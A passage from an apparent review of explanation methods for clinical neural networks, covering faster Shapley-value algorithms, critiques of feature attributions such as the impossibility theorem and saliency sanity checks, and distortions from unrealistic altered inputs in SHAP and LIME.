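For the earlier two-factor risk model with two background patients, GradientSHAP approaches the Shapley values, 0.175 for *A* and 0.325 for *B*. But with a single background record, GradientSHAP approaches the Integrated Gradients attributions, and DeepSHAP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT. Both can therefore differ from the Shapley values, as Integrated Gradients did for *x*²*y* and DeepLIFT for the toy network.

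DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are saliency methods that use a background set instead of a single baseline, which helps when no single reference patient is an obvious choice. They are fast because they are saliency methods. For the intensive-care network, DeepSHAP with 100 background records takes about as much computation as 400 forward passes, and GradientSHAP with 200 random points takes about as much as 600. But like other saliency methods, they need the network's weights, and their results generally only approximate the Shapley values.

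Researchers can therefore report "SHAP values" for a deep network in a clinical paper without having sampled any coalitions. Readers need to know which algorithm the researchers used to tell whether the arguments for Shapley values, or the complaints about how long they take to compute, apply.

### Training a second network to explain the first

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every patient, even one almost identical to the last. FastSHAP instead trains a second network, called an explainer, to compute all the attributions from a patient's data in one forward pass.

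Training it on correct Shapley values would require calculating them for thousands of patients first. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by using KernelSHAP's regression as the training objective. At each step, the software picks a random patient and a random coalition *S*, with the same weights as KernelSHAP, and runs the original model on that coalition. It then adjusts the explainer to reduce the following error:

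error = [ *v*(*S*) − Σ φᵢ(*x*) ]²

As in Shapley's formula, *v*(*S*) is the change in output that the coalition *S* produces. The sum adds the explainer's attributions φᵢ(*x*) for the features in *S*. In the risk model, factor *A* alone raises the risk by 0.2. If the explainer gives *A* 0.35, the error for the coalition containing only *A* is 0.15², or 0.0225. The error can't be zero for every coalition, because *A* and *B* interact. Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the attributions must add up to the full change in output, the explainer with the lowest average error gives the exact Shapley values.

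An explainer only approximates Shapley values, so its attributions may not add up to the correct total. The software can correct this by dividing the shortfall equally among the attributions. If the explainer gives 0.30 and 0.22 when the total should be 0.60, each attribution rises by 0.04. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never makes the estimates worse overall.

On a bank's marketing data with 17 features, several sampling methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 runs of the model to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. On three other tabular datasets, they needed between 200 and 2,000. The researchers also timed explanations for 1,000 photographs from the Imagenette dataset, dividing each image into 196 patches for FastSHAP and KernelSHAP.

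| Method | Training, minutes | Explaining 1,000 images, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 146.49 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | none | 0.92 |
| DeepSHAP | none | 6.01 |
| KernelSHAP | none | 1,089.50 |

On speed alone, FastSHAP is a strong rival to KernelSHAP but a weak one to saliency methods. KernelSHAP takes about 65 seconds per image, so the time FastSHAP saves makes up for its training time after about 135 images. Compared with Integrated Gradients, a saliency method, FastSHAP needs about 166,000 images to make up that time. On CIFAR-10, a larger set of small photographs, training took more than eleven and a half hours.

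Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found a simpler way to train an explainer. They run KernelSHAP briefly on each training example and train the explainer on its rough estimates as if they were correct. This works because random errors tend to cancel out when a network fits estimates that are too high for some patients and too low for similar ones. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel, and the explainer learned the wrong values when the researchers trained it on biased estimates.

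Their explainer was a vision transformer, an image network that treats patches as tokens, and followed earlier work on estimating Shapley values with such networks. When trained on rough estimates from as few as 512 coalitions per image, it produced attributions much more accurate than those estimates. Covert and colleagues estimated that KernelSHAP would need 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions to reach about the same error. They also compared the two approaches with the same total computation, including training. KernelSHAP used 2,440 coalitions per image, and the explainer's training data used 2,257 to allow for the computation spent on training. The explainer was more accurate for every dataset size they tried, from 250 images to 10,000. Training an explainer can therefore reduce the total computation even for a few hundred patients, which is a better result than the FastSHAP timings might suggest.

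In *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) train one transformer to output both the prediction and its Shapley values. On four datasets it produced explanations about three to five times as fast as TimeSHAP, with similar faithfulness scores. But a hospital can't apply this method to a network it already uses, because it is part of the network's training.

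A trained explainer's output depends on the patients in its training data, whereas KernelSHAP's estimate for one patient depends only on that patient, the model and the background set. Someone with a rare disease, or from a hospital with different equipment, may therefore get a wrong explanation from the explainer even if the prediction is right. The usual check, that the attributions add up to the change in output, can't detect this error once the software has forced the total to be correct. Jethani and colleagues and Covert and colleagues both tested their explainers on new examples, but from the same datasets, so their results are weak evidence of how explainers perform on unfamiliar kinds of patient. This matters most to a developer looking for a fault that affects one patient in several thousand, since the explainer will have had few such patients to learn from. Running KernelSHAP on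 a sample of unusual patients and comparing the results would be a sensible precaution.

### Better sampling and guaranteed bounds

Choosing coalitions more carefully can save computation with almost no extra work. One simple method pairs each random coalition with its opposite, which keeps exactly the features that the first one replaced. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on three tabular datasets, plain KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match FastSHAP's accuracy, while the paired version needed 250 to 1,000.

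Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, changes how often each size of coalition is sampled. KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, 39 per cent of coalitions sampled in proportion to those weights contain either one feature or nine. Leverage SHAP instead samples in proportion to leverage, a statistical measure of how strongly one data point can influence a regression. This makes every size of coalition equally likely and lowers that share to 22 per cent. Musco and Witter proved that the number of coalitions needed for a good estimate grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but a network with thousands of inputs still needs thousands of runs per patient.

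Such estimates are hard to check on neural networks because the exact values are usually unknown. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate the exact values without running the network on every coalition. This doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because the values may still be easy to compute for some networks.

Verified SHAP works with whole groups of coalitions. It passes a range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a lower and an upper limit on the output for every coalition in the group. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the group in two, according to whether one chosen feature is present, and tries again. The toy network shows why this can save work:

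score = 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) − max(0, *a* − *b*)

The patient has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and the baseline is zero for both. If *a* is absent, neither unit can become active, whether or not *b* is present, so the score is 0. If *a* is present, neither sum can fall below zero, and the score is 3*b* − 1. Splitting on whether *a* is present turns the network into two linear formulas, for which the Shapley values are easy to calculate. In a network with many features, one such split can determine the scores of millions of coalitions.

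Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with plain enumeration on networks trained on tabular data, using 100 background records. Enumeration was faster for up to 2²⁰ coalitions, or 20 features, but beyond that it ran out of memory on a processor with 48 gigabytes. Verified SHAP obtained exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions, taking a median of 316 seconds for the largest case. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, it didn't reach exact values within the ten-minute limit, but it found each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output in 49 seconds and to within 1 per cent in 322 seconds. On sonar data with 60 features, it reached the 10 per cent bounds in 13 seconds but got no further. It couldn't find tight bounds on three other datasets, even though they had fewer than 60 features.

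A 10 per cent bound is loose for individual features. If the network's output is 0.7, each attribution could be off by 0.07 in either direction. If 60 features together account for a rise of 0.6, the average attribution is 0.01, so for most features the bounds wouldn't show whether the contribution was positive or negative.

Boetius and colleagues computed exact Shapley values in 34 seconds for a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They divided an image into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, which gives 2⁶⁴ coalitions. They explain that the algorithm could handle many coalitions together because the network's output was the same across them. This is probably because MNIST digits appear on a black background and the baseline was also black, so removing an empty patch changed nothing. If 40 of the 64 patches were empty, there would be only 2²⁴ different images. A chest X-ray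 has far fewer empty patches, and with a background set of real X-rays, removing almost any patch would change the image.

Verified SHAP is therefore unlikely to explain large clinical networks soon, but researchers can already use its exact values to test faster methods. Boetius and colleagues used them to show that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on neural networks with more features than earlier tests could handle.

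### What this means for the intensive-care network

The table below shows the estimated time for one explanation of the intensive-care network, assuming each forward pass takes one millisecond. The six-hour blocks are the 136 described above.

| Method | Time per patient | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 background records | 16 minutes | nothing |
| KernelSHAP, six-hour blocks, 100 background records | 4 minutes | hourly detail |
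| KernelSHAP, six-hour blocks, one reference patient | 2.3 seconds | hourly detail and the comparison with many patients |
| GradientSHAP, 200 random points | 0.6 seconds | exact agreement with Shapley values |
| DeepSHAP, 100 background records | 0.4 seconds | exact agreement with Shapley values |
| Trained explainer | about a millisecond | training time and reliability on unusual patients |

For a clinician with one patient, merging inputs is probably the best of these solutions. It reduces the amount of computation, works without access to the model's weights and needs no training. The loss of detail may not matter much, since a doctor is more likely to ask about a patient's blood pressure overnight than at three in the morning. The lost detail matters more when a single event, such as one dose of a drug, could explain the prediction.

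Merging inputs also saves developers time. At 10,000 passes a second, explaining all 523,208 test predictions in the hourly task would take about a day and a half with six-hour blocks and one reference patient, compared with a year and a half for KernelSHAP on the separate inputs with 100 background records. A trained explainer could do it in minutes, but most of the computation would move to training the explainer, which the developer would have to repeat whenever the prediction model changed. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP avoid the long training and most of the sampling, but their values may not satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, which matters to anyone who chooses them for those axioms.

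## The case against relying on any of these attributions

Saliency methods and faster Shapley algorithms save time, but they still give the doctor one number per input, and some researchers think these numbers are unreliable. In their view, switching from SHAP to a saliency method lets a hospital produce more explanations without making them more reliable. They point to a theorem that covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and to experiments in which some saliency maps barely changed after researchers scrambled the network. Critics in medicine recommend either models simple enough to need no separate explanation or thorough testing of the model's predictions.

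### Questions that attributions can't answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

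Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a person who sees only the attributions can infer about how the model behaves near a given patient, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, or change it at all. The first question matters to anyone who wants to know which change would lower the patient's risk, and the second to a developer who suspects that the network relies on a hospital's marker.

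A model with a single input, heart rate, is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is 80 beats a minute, where the risk is 0.1, and the patient's heart rate is 120, where the risk is 0.3. With only one feature, every complete method must give heart rate an attribution of 0.2. Here are three models that fit this description:

| How risk depends on heart rate | Attribution at 120 | Risk if heart rate falls to 115 |
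|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 80 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| Rises to 0.5 at 100, then falls steadily | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Rises to 0.3 at 110, then stays level | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A slower heart rate lowers the predicted risk in the first model, raises it in the second and makes no difference in the third. A fourth model could match the first exactly between 110 and 130 and still get a different attribution for heart rate. If its predicted risk at the baseline were 0.3, the attribution would be zero.

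Adding more features doesn't help. If the other features contribute through separate functions, linearity guarantees that heart rate still gets an attribution of 0.2. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent all these models, so the attribution can't rule any of them out.

The theorem covers any rule a user might have for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls. The rule's sensitivity and specificity are its chances of being right in the two cases, each calculated for the least favourable network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 and 0.5, and always giving the same answer scores 1 and 0, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

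Requiring a guarantee for the worst-case network is demanding, so they also looked at averages over very simple models. Take *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, where the patient has *x* = 1 and half the background records are at −0.8 and half at 0.8. With *a* = 1, the patient's output is 0 and the background average is 0.64. The attribution is the difference, −0.64, even though the output is rising at *x* = 1. If *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and the slope at *x* = 1 have opposite signs for about 31 per cent of models.

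In this example, the plain gradient always has the correct sign because it measures the slope at the patient's own value. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were meant to improve on the gradient by comparing the patient's value with a baseline, but that comparison misleads users who are asking about small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five small tables (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

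The results on tabular data are more worrying for clinical work than the image results, because each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and hardly anyone needs to know what one pixel does. However, none of the eight datasets contained patient records.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what would happen if a feature changed. An attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients instead divides the gap between this patient's prediction and the baseline's among the features. Heart rate does account for the whole rise of 0.2 in all three models, so reading the attribution that way is correct. But it is very natural to misread "heart rate: +0.2" as meaning that a slower heart rate would lower the predicted risk.

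Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. But a criterion can also have a Shapley value of zero when its benefits in some combinations of criteria cancel its harms in others.

The proof covers inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. It doesn't cover yes-or-no inputs, such as the presence of a diagnosis code, which make up much of an electronic health record. It also doesn't show that attributions from a particular trained network are uninformative. If the network is nearly linear around the patient's inputs, all the usual methods describe it well there, but the user can't tell from the attributions whether the network is nearly linear.

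Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that. In one of their examples, a developer wants to know whether a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray affects the output. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1 per cent from a 5 per cent change in the pixels, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. That is about 2 per cent of the runs KernelSHAP needs for one intensive-care patient with 100 background records. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this works for testing a specific suspicion but not for a general search.

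The marker swaps on COVID-19 X-rays, described in the first section, were a query of this kind. They tested whether the markers highlighted in the heatmaps affected the model's predictions. Such tests also use altered inputs, so any doubts about the altered copies in LIME and SHAP apply to these tests too.

### Scrambling the network

More basically, an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the new saliency map with the original at each stage. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues point out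 that if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans, it can't have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

They ran the tests on networks for photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The table gives their results for scrambled weights.

| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Pass |
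| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the object remained, but the signs changed | Unclear |

Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that sets negative values to zero at each unit during the backward pass. This makes sharper pictures, but the toy network from earlier shows what it can lose:

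score = 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) − max(0, *a* − *b*)

For the patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the true derivatives are 1 and 3. Guided Backprop drops the −1 from the second unit and gives 2 for both inputs. It would still give 2 for both if that unit's weight were −100, although the true derivatives would be −98 and 102. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backprop map and has the same weakness.

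Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result because both multiply by the input. With a zero baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape appears even in a map from a random network. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps looked alike before and after they scrambled the weights. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

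The danger is that a person can't tell by looking whether a map came from a trained network or a scrambled one. In a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map after several stages of scrambling. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. A radiologist who sees the edges of the heart and ribs highlighted might well think that the network had used sensible parts of the image.

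### Is the scrambling test fair?

Many people took these results as evidence against saliency methods in general. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), for example, stresses that only two of the methods fully passed. Later work has considerably weakened that interpretation.

One objection is that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Sundararajan and Taly. It is reassuring for explanations of clinical tables, where users normally see whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, but less so for heatmaps that show only the size of each attribution.

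Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. Similar maps for the two networks are therefore no evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random one. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the right object. They judged only a modest number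 of example images by eye, but they knew which object a correct map should highlight.

Binder and colleagues found two further faults. One is that the test rewards a method for producing a different map after scrambling, so it favors noisy maps. They proved that a map of random numbers gets close to the best possible score on the usual measure of similarity. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why the plain gradient did so well.

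Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers working, and the features they respond to strongly continue to dominate. If half the signals entering a randomised unit are ten times as large as the other half, random weights will let the weak half outweigh the strong half only about 6 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged, the class scores after scrambling one layer still resembled the original scores. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the scrambling test.

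Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the network at all, but can't rank methods that do. Consistent with the first point, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, responded to scrambling.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents the main revision of the test, in two versions. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage a method gets from being noisy. The other scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps directly. Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient on the second version. All the methods responded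 to scrambling to some degree, so all passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no, but all scored poorly in absolute terms and none was consistently best. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) and a version of LRP ranked slightly below random attributions.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second revision scored between 0.55 and 0.74, only slightly better than the original's 0.52 to 0.69. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports passing it as evidence that a new network's maps show what the network really uses, but a pass cannot establish that.

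The scrambling tests are therefore a good reason not to trust a heatmap just because it looks sensible, but they are only weak evidence against Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. The impossibility theorem is the stronger objection to switching methods, since it applies equally to SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

### Simpler models or better validation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. For important decisions, she thinks developers should instead build models that people can understand directly, such as short scoring systems or small decision trees. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model makes its predictions.

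The obvious objection is that simple models may predict worse. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, responds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people never try to build an equally accurate interpretable model. The argument is serious when the data are clinical tables. In the dementia study described earlier, tree models did better than the neural network, so the network was unnecessary. But large collections of trees are not interpretable in Rudin's sense either, and they beat linear models on the medical datasets used by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues. The argument is harder to apply to X-rays and pathology slides, where the inputs are pixels and a short list of rules about pixels would mean nothing to a doctor.

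In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They see more use for explanations in aggregate, for example when a developer looks for a fault across many cases. For a single patient, the doctor usually has only intuition to judge whether the explanation makes sense. If a heatmap covers part of a lung where the doctor sees an abnormality, the doctor may assume that the network responded to it, when it could have responded to something else in the same place. They accept black-box models, but would rather have developers validate a model's performance thoroughly, on different groups of patients and in different hospitals, than rely on these explanations.

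The pneumonia network described earlier partly supports the case against relying on attributions. Its weaker results at a new hospital system were enough to show, without a heatmap, that it was unreliable elsewhere, but those results alone wouldn't have shown why.

### The reply from Cinà and colleagues

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept most of the facts behind seven criticisms of explainable AI. They agree that explanations can be wrong, that users tend to believe explanations that confirm their own views, and that no objective standard exists for judging an explanation. They don't think these problems justify giving up on explainable AI. They point out that researchers often misuse *p*-values, yet nobody concludes that medicine should abandon significance tests. They recommend training users and developing better methods.

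Their best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that a feature in a patient's record has a clear meaning, while a pixel means nothing by itself. When an explanation highlights an area of an image, a doctor can't know whether the network recognised a kidney there or something unrelated. If the explanation instead singles out body mass index and glucose, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible, or may notice that the model gave little weight to a laboratory result that looks alarming.

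This answers the point about heatmaps but not the objection from Bilodeau and colleagues, because a doctor who knows what glucose is can still be wrong about how the prediction would change if glucose fell. Their theorem also covers continuous inputs such as glucose.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and validation a false dichotomy. They argue that every model should be thoroughly evaluated, and that whether it also needs an explanation depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one, while a model that predicts complications might. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often include unrepresentative patients, so it helps if developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

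Cinà and colleagues argue that a prediction model is more like a radiography machine than a drug, because the machine can fail in ways that someone has to control, so only trained specialists may operate it. They are replying to critics, who often say that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, a 2022 preprint, called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and said that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. The published version is more cautious. It calls explainable AI "a useful tool" and says developers "may" discard models for this reason. The paper also agrees with Rudin in part, saying that developers should use a simple model whenever possible.

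### What would count as evidence

Rudin's position depends on a claim about accuracy, so the evidence against it would be a clinical task on which people seriously tried to build an interpretable model and still couldn't match the black box. A comparison with an off-the-shelf logistic regression wouldn't be enough, because she complains that developers don't try hard enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask for a defined question and a method whose error rate on that question is known. A method wouldn't meet that standard just by looking convincing to doctors or satisfying another set of axioms.

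Ghassemi and colleagues give the most weight to evidence of how well the model performs on new patients. Showing explanations at the bedside would presumably require evidence that doctors make better decisions with the prediction and its explanation than with the prediction alone, including when the prediction is wrong. Cinà and colleagues would have little reason to object to such a study, since they want more experiments with users. But they would also count it in favor of attributions if a developer used them to discover that a model was biased, even if the same attributions did not help doctors. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept that example too, because their objection is to explanations for individual patients.

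## Whether altered inputs give a false picture of the network

Even if LIME and SHAP ran instantly, their explanations could be wrong, because both methods rely on the network's outputs for made-up patients.

### Impossible patients

When the kidneys fail, creatinine builds up in the blood and potassium often rises with it. KernelSHAP does not account for this link. If a coalition keeps the patient's creatinine but not the potassium, it fills in potassium values from the background set, where most patients may have healthy kidneys. The network then makes a prediction for a combination of values that may almost never have occurred in its training data.

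Some altered records are impossible. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which the same person is both "never married" and a husband. The intensive-care network described earlier could also receive impossible records, because its software turns each categorical variable into several yes-or-no inputs. If KernelSHAP treats all 3,648 inputs as separate features, an altered record can be in two categories of one variable at the same hour, or in none. LIME creates similarly unrealistic chest X-rays when it greys out patches of lung.

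These copies matter because training fits the network's weights to real patients and does little to constrain its output for other inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model with a feature calculated from two others, as body mass index is from height and weight. Almost every altered copy breaks the formula. The model has learned little about such inputs, so its output for them may be irrelevant to a real patient, but it still affects the explanation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) warns that a developer could even build a model deliberately to mislead these explainers.

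Part of the distortion may be easy to remove. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) left the network unchanged and trained one linear layer to correct its outputs. This consistently reduced the bias from incomplete inputs on medical images, text and tables, and worked about as well as, or better than, remedies that need more computation, such as retraining. That suggests some of the error is a general shift in the output whenever something is missing, for example towards "pneumonia" for any partly grey X-ray. It is less clear that such a correction would help when every value is present but the combination is impossible.

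### Two measurements that always agree

Correlated features also make it unclear which of them should get the credit. Suppose a record contains body temperature twice, in Celsius (*x*₁) and in Fahrenheit (*x*₂), both rescaled so that the average patient has 0 and this patient has 1. The two always agree, and the network uses only the Celsius reading:

*f* = *x*₁

To calculate Shapley values, we need the network's output when only one of the readings is known. There are two common ways to define it:

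- **Marginal:** *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)]. The features in coalition *S* keep the patient's values, and the rest come from the background set, whatever the patient's values are.
- **Conditional:** *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]. The average covers only patients who match this one on every feature in *S*.

E means an average, and both versions subtract the average output for all patients, which is 0 here. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls the marginal version "off-manifold" because its mixtures generally lie far from the real data. It calls the conditional version "on-manifold".

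The definitions differ when only the Fahrenheit reading is known. The marginal version fills in other patients' Celsius readings, which average 0. The conditional version uses only patients with the same Fahrenheit reading, who all have a Celsius reading of 1.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only *x*₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only *x*₂ known | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
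| Shapley value of *x*₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of *x*₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

Marginal values show which inputs the network uses directly, while conditional values show which measurements carry information about its prediction. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". A developer checking whether a network uses BMI or weight needs marginal values, which Chen and colleagues consider useful for debugging. Someone who suspects that a network discriminates by ethnicity through postcodes might prefer conditional values, because these can credit ethnicity even if the network never uses it directly.

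A drawback of marginal Shapley values is that they can differ between formulas that training can't distinguish. The formulas *f* = *x*₁ and *f* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ agree for every real patient, yet the marginal values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0 for the first and 3 and −2 for the second. The difference is real, since a network with the second formula would go badly wrong if one of the readings failed, but it has no effect on patients whose readings are correct. The conditional values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both formulas.

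Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, while KernelSHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which gives marginal values. A researcher who has read only the definition could easily think KernelSHAP avoids creating impossible patients.

Conditional values are much harder to compute. With thousands of inputs, hardly any two patients match on even a few dozen of them, so the researcher needs a second model to predict the missing features from the known ones. According to *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), a common choice is the multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. This may be reasonable for blood pressure, but it describes diagnosis codes poorly. Marzouk and colleagues show that the difficulty extends even to decision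 trees. When a set of real records supplies the distribution, a tree's marginal values can be computed in polynomial time, but its conditional values are NP-hard to compute.

Conditional values also depend on how many times the same information appears in the record. Suppose that knowing factor *A* raises the expected risk by 0.2, knowing *B* raises it by 0.1, and knowing both raises it by 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.35 for *A* and 0.25 for *B*. If the record also contains an exact copy of *B*, the formulas in Kumar and colleagues give 0.4 to *A* and 0.1 to each copy of *B*. The total for *B* falls from 0.25 to 0.2, although the copy adds no information about the patient.

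*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap, which restricts the altered inputs to regions where real data are reasonably common. In a simulation with two features, the model used only one, so the other's ideal attribution was zero. As the correlation between the features increased, ManifoldShap's values changed much less than conditional Shapley values did. But at a correlation of 0.99, the two methods behaved similarly because very few realistic combinations of the features were left.

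A simpler remedy is to put features that move together into one group. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend this for cancer records. In the temperature example, a group containing both readings gets a value of 1 under either definition and for either formula. Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions, and grouping the inputs that encode one categorical variable stops KernelSHAP from putting a patient in two categories at once. Grouping can't show which temperature reading the network uses, but a doctor has little need to know that. In a patient with several connected illnesses, the groups themselves may still be correlated.

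### How LIME's settings change its answer

LIME creates unrealistic copies too, and its user has to choose how quickly a copy loses weight as it becomes less like the patient. The toy network shows how much this can matter:

score = 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) − max(0, *a* − *b*)

The patient has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Suppose LIME removes a feature by setting it to zero. Adding *a* lowers the score by 1 when *b* is absent but raises it by 0.5 when *b* is present. LIME's coefficient for *a* averages these two effects, and a narrower neighbourhood gives more weight to copies in which *b* is present. The table shows the coefficient for several neighbourhood widths. A copy with both features removed gets the square of the weight in the left-hand column.

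| Weight of a copy with one feature removed | Coefficient of *a* | Coefficient of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide neighbourhood) | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| close to 0 (very narrow) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

So *a* counts against the outcome, has no effect or counts in favour of it, depending on a setting that a doctor will probably never see.

For images, the explanation also depends on how the image is divided into patches. Suppose an X-ray network detects pneumonia if either half of an abnormal area is visible. If the border between two patches runs through the middle of that area, hiding either patch alone doesn't change the prediction, and LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives both patches a score of roughly zero. If the area falls within a single patch, LIME attributes the detection entirely to that patch.

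LIME also chooses its copies at random, so a different random seed gives different attributions. For a rough estimate of the error this causes, assume that LIME switches each feature off in half of its 5,000 copies and weights the copies equally, and that the network's outputs typically differ from the best linear fit by 0.05. With 17 variables, the random error in each coefficient is about 0.0014, which is tolerable compared with the average attribution of 0.018 calculated earlier. With 3,648 inputs, the error is about 0.0027 but the average attribution is only 0.00008, so most of the ranking would be noise. LIME usually reports only a few features, but it picks them from the same noisy data, so it may pick different ones on the next run.

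In the dementia study described earlier, tiny changes to a person's data shifted LIME's attributions for the neural networks more than SHAP's. Some shift is legitimate, since the network's behaviour may change a little too. But both methods were explaining the same networks, so the extra shift in LIME's attributions probably comes from the method itself.

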